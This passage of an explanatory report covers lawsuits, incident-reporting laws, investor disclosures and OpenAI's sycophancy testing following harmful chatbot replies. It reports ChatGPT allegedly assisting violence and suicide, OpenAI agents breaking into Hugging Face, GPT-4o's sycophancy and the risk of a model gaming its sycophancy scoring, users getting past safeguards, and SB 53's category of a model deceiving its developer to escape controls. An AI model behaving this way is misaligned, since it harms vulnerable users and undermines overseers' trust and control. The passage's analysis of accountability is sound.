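The claim about the police depends on what Van Rootselaar typed and who at OpenAI knew, so it would stand even if all of ChatGPT's replies had been faultless. Tumbler Ridge is a case about harmful outputs only because of the other claim, that ChatGPT's replies aided her. That claim is probably harder to prove, since she brought up violence herself and might have attacked without any encouragement. Neither claim has reached trial. The court has set a hearing on OpenAI's motion to dismiss for 11 February 2027.

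### State attorneys general

Kentucky sued Character.AI in early 2026, the first state action against an AI chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). In June, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Florida calls ChatGPT a defective product and cites mass shootings, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed eight more suits against OpenAI.

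These eight states rely mainly on consumer protection law. They argue that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. In many states, an attorney general bringing such a claim does not have to prove that a deceptive statement injured a particular person, so a documented harmful reply can be useful even if nobody acted on it. A single reply can refute a specific promise but does little to disprove a general assurance that safety matters, and OpenAI now says that "no system can be perfect".

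According to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the states' complaints give examples of ChatGPT promoting or assisting violence and suicide, encouraging delusions and giving dangerous medical advice, as well as much milder examples such as bad tax advice. The states also cite whistleblowers and say that users can easily circumvent the safeguards. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) adds that the alleged help with violence includes planning mass shootings.

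The best-established case in the complaints is the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, for which the states can quote the company's admissions. Iowa bases a separate claim on OpenAI's testing of such agents. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some of the states' demands would restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI could demonstrate that the models were aligned with human values. The break-in supports these demands better than bad replies to teenagers do, since such replies are a reason to change ChatGPT but little reason to restrict self-improving models.

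The eight attorneys general's suits provide little more evidence about ChatGPT than one suit would, because the states coordinated them and share lawyers. Bernard and Hendrix found large identical passages in the complaints. Each suit still matters legally, because courts in the eight states may interpret their statutes differently.

OpenAI replied that it had already built protections for children into ChatGPT. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, also reports the company's figures that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information, productivity or building skills, and that they average under 15 minutes a day. Those figures describe typical use, so they would barely change if one teenager talked to the chatbot about suicide for hours every night.

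### The prosecutors' appeal on gun violence

On 3 December 2026, the coalition Prosecutors Against Gun Violence wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other AI companies to ask for five safeguards, according to ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026). One is a crisis mode for users who combine an interest in firearms with violent or suicidal intent. Users could not switch it off by calling the conversation role-play. The coalition also wants people to review high-risk conversations about firearms and refer serious threats to the police or mental health crisis teams.

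The letter signed by 21 prosecutors relies on three examples and did not have to meet a standard of proof. It followed reports that linked AI chats to the Tumbler Ridge shooting and to suicides in Florida and Texas. The Florida example is a 14-year-old who discussed suicide with a Character.AI chatbot before he shot himself in 2024, which matches the death of Sewell Setzer. The prosecutors used his case in a public argument almost a year after the settlement, although no court had ruled on the cause of his death.

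Three examples are enough to justify the meetings that the prosecutors requested. They cannot support the claims that many platforms "continually neglect" to flag dangerous conversations or that the threat is growing, because those are claims about rates. The demand for a crisis mode that stays on when users reword their prompts is better supported, since the Government Accountability Office's investigators got past the safeguards of all four chatbots they tested.

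### What companies must report to regulators

Few laws require companies to report AI incidents, and the main ones cover a small part of what can go wrong.

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Mainly providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants | Serious incidents | 15 days at most, 10 after a death, and 2 for the most widespread harms |
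| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning roughly the most capable ones | Serious incidents | Without undue delay |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, trained with more than 10^26 operations | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | Safety incidents on a similarly large scale | 72 hours |

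Under the EU law, an incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. SB 53 covers four kinds of incident. Three require actual harm: theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury, loss of control of a model with the same result, and harm from a "catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a few specified causes, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon. The fourth kind requires no injury and occurs when a model, outside a test, deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

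Most of the cases in this field would not qualify as serious incidents under the EU law. Neither Gemini's "please die" reply nor Mindgard's pictures injured anyone in the way the definition requires. A general-purpose chatbot is not normally a "high-risk" system under the law, so Article 73 would rarely apply. Article 55 applies only to the model's provider, so a small company that builds a companion app on someone else's model has no duty under it, even if the harm occurs in its app.

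The Tumbler Ridge shooting shows how narrow SB 53 is. Even if ChatGPT did encourage the shooter, a person firing a gun is not one of the causes the law lists, and OpenAI had not lost control of the model. A similar attack in Europe might have to be reported under Article 55, because the EU definition includes harm that a model indirectly leads to. The company would then have to decide for itself whether its chatbot had contributed, which is what the parties in such a lawsuit dispute.

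Mengesha and colleagues found that, as of May 2026, no other jurisdiction required AI-specific incident reports or encouraged voluntary ones. They also point out that no one is required to publish the reports companies make. In the EU, these reports go to different authorities, which have no mandate to combine them. Better reporting to regulators may therefore add nothing to the public databases.

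California's SB 243, a separate law on companion chatbots, will require operators to report each year, from July 2027, how often they referred users to crisis services. These reports will be the state's first regular official count of this kind, but they will count referrals, not harmful replies. ChatGPT's 500 messages urging Van Rootselaar to seek help would therefore count in its favor.

### What companies tell their investors

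Companies that sell shares in the United States must also disclose "material" risks, meaning those that a reasonable investor would consider important, in filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They can be liable for misleading statements. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) tested whether these filings cover the harm that AI systems do. They used language models to sort 9,001 incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies into the same 24 types of risk. For 1,901 incidents, they could compare a company's disclosures before and after the incident.

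In half of these incidents (950), the company did not disclose that type of risk before or after the incident. In 845 it disclosed the risk both before and after, and in 99 only after. Companies disclosed the matching risk for 67% of system failures, such as false answers and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. Allmendinger and colleagues think this is because system failures cost the company money, while nobody in particular can sue over damage to public debate.

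Gemini's threat to the student is one of the 845 incidents. It counts because Alphabet, Google's parent company, had warned investors about that general type of risk before and after November 2024, whether or not it told them about the student. An investor who read only the filings would learn almost nothing about what chatbots had done, because companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents (1.7%). They revised a risk warning to reflect the specific incident in only 23 cases.

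Disclosure has improved. The share of incidents whose risk type a company never disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. For a group of risks that includes toxic content and unsafe use, it fell from 76% before 2024 to 30% since. Some of that may be boilerplate, because a company that mentions more types of risk will match more incidents even if it has learned nothing. To check how many matches could be due to chance, the team shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within each year. With the types shuffled, companies would have disclosed 54% of system failures and 29% of social harms in advance. The real figures were 62% and 1%, so chance explains much of the first result but not the second.

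The matching was lenient, so 50% is best treated as an upper limit on the share of incidents the filings cover. The language models' results closely matched a human coder's, but the coder checked only 100 incidents and 100 passages. The biggest limitation for harmful outputs is that 75% of the 9,001 incidents involved no company that files with the SEC. The sample therefore excluded OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any included company except Alphabet.

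Lawsuits may do more than the incidents themselves to change what companies disclose to investors, since a lawsuit is plainly a financial risk. A model's reply that was not material on its own can become material once an attorney general cites it. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public when several states subpoenaed it in June 2026, and The Next Web expected that the company would have to disclose Florida's suit to investors.

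### A public case as a product test

Companies also use public cases to design tests, and they publish some of the results in system cards. OpenAI's GPT-5 System Card of August 2025 mentions the sycophantic GPT-4o update that the company withdrew that spring, and describes how OpenAI scored replies for sycophancy and used the scores in training GPT-5. On OpenAI's offline test, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 and the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 (lower is better).

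OpenAI also sampled replies at random from early trials with real users, and found that sycophancy was less common than with GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. This is a much better use of a case than blocking the prompts that had embarrassed the company, because it measures the general fault in ordinary conversations. But OpenAI's scoring defined what counted as sycophancy in both training and the offline test, so a model could have learned to score well while still flattering people in ways the scoring missed. As with its figures on self-harm, OpenAI published the reductions without the underlying rates.
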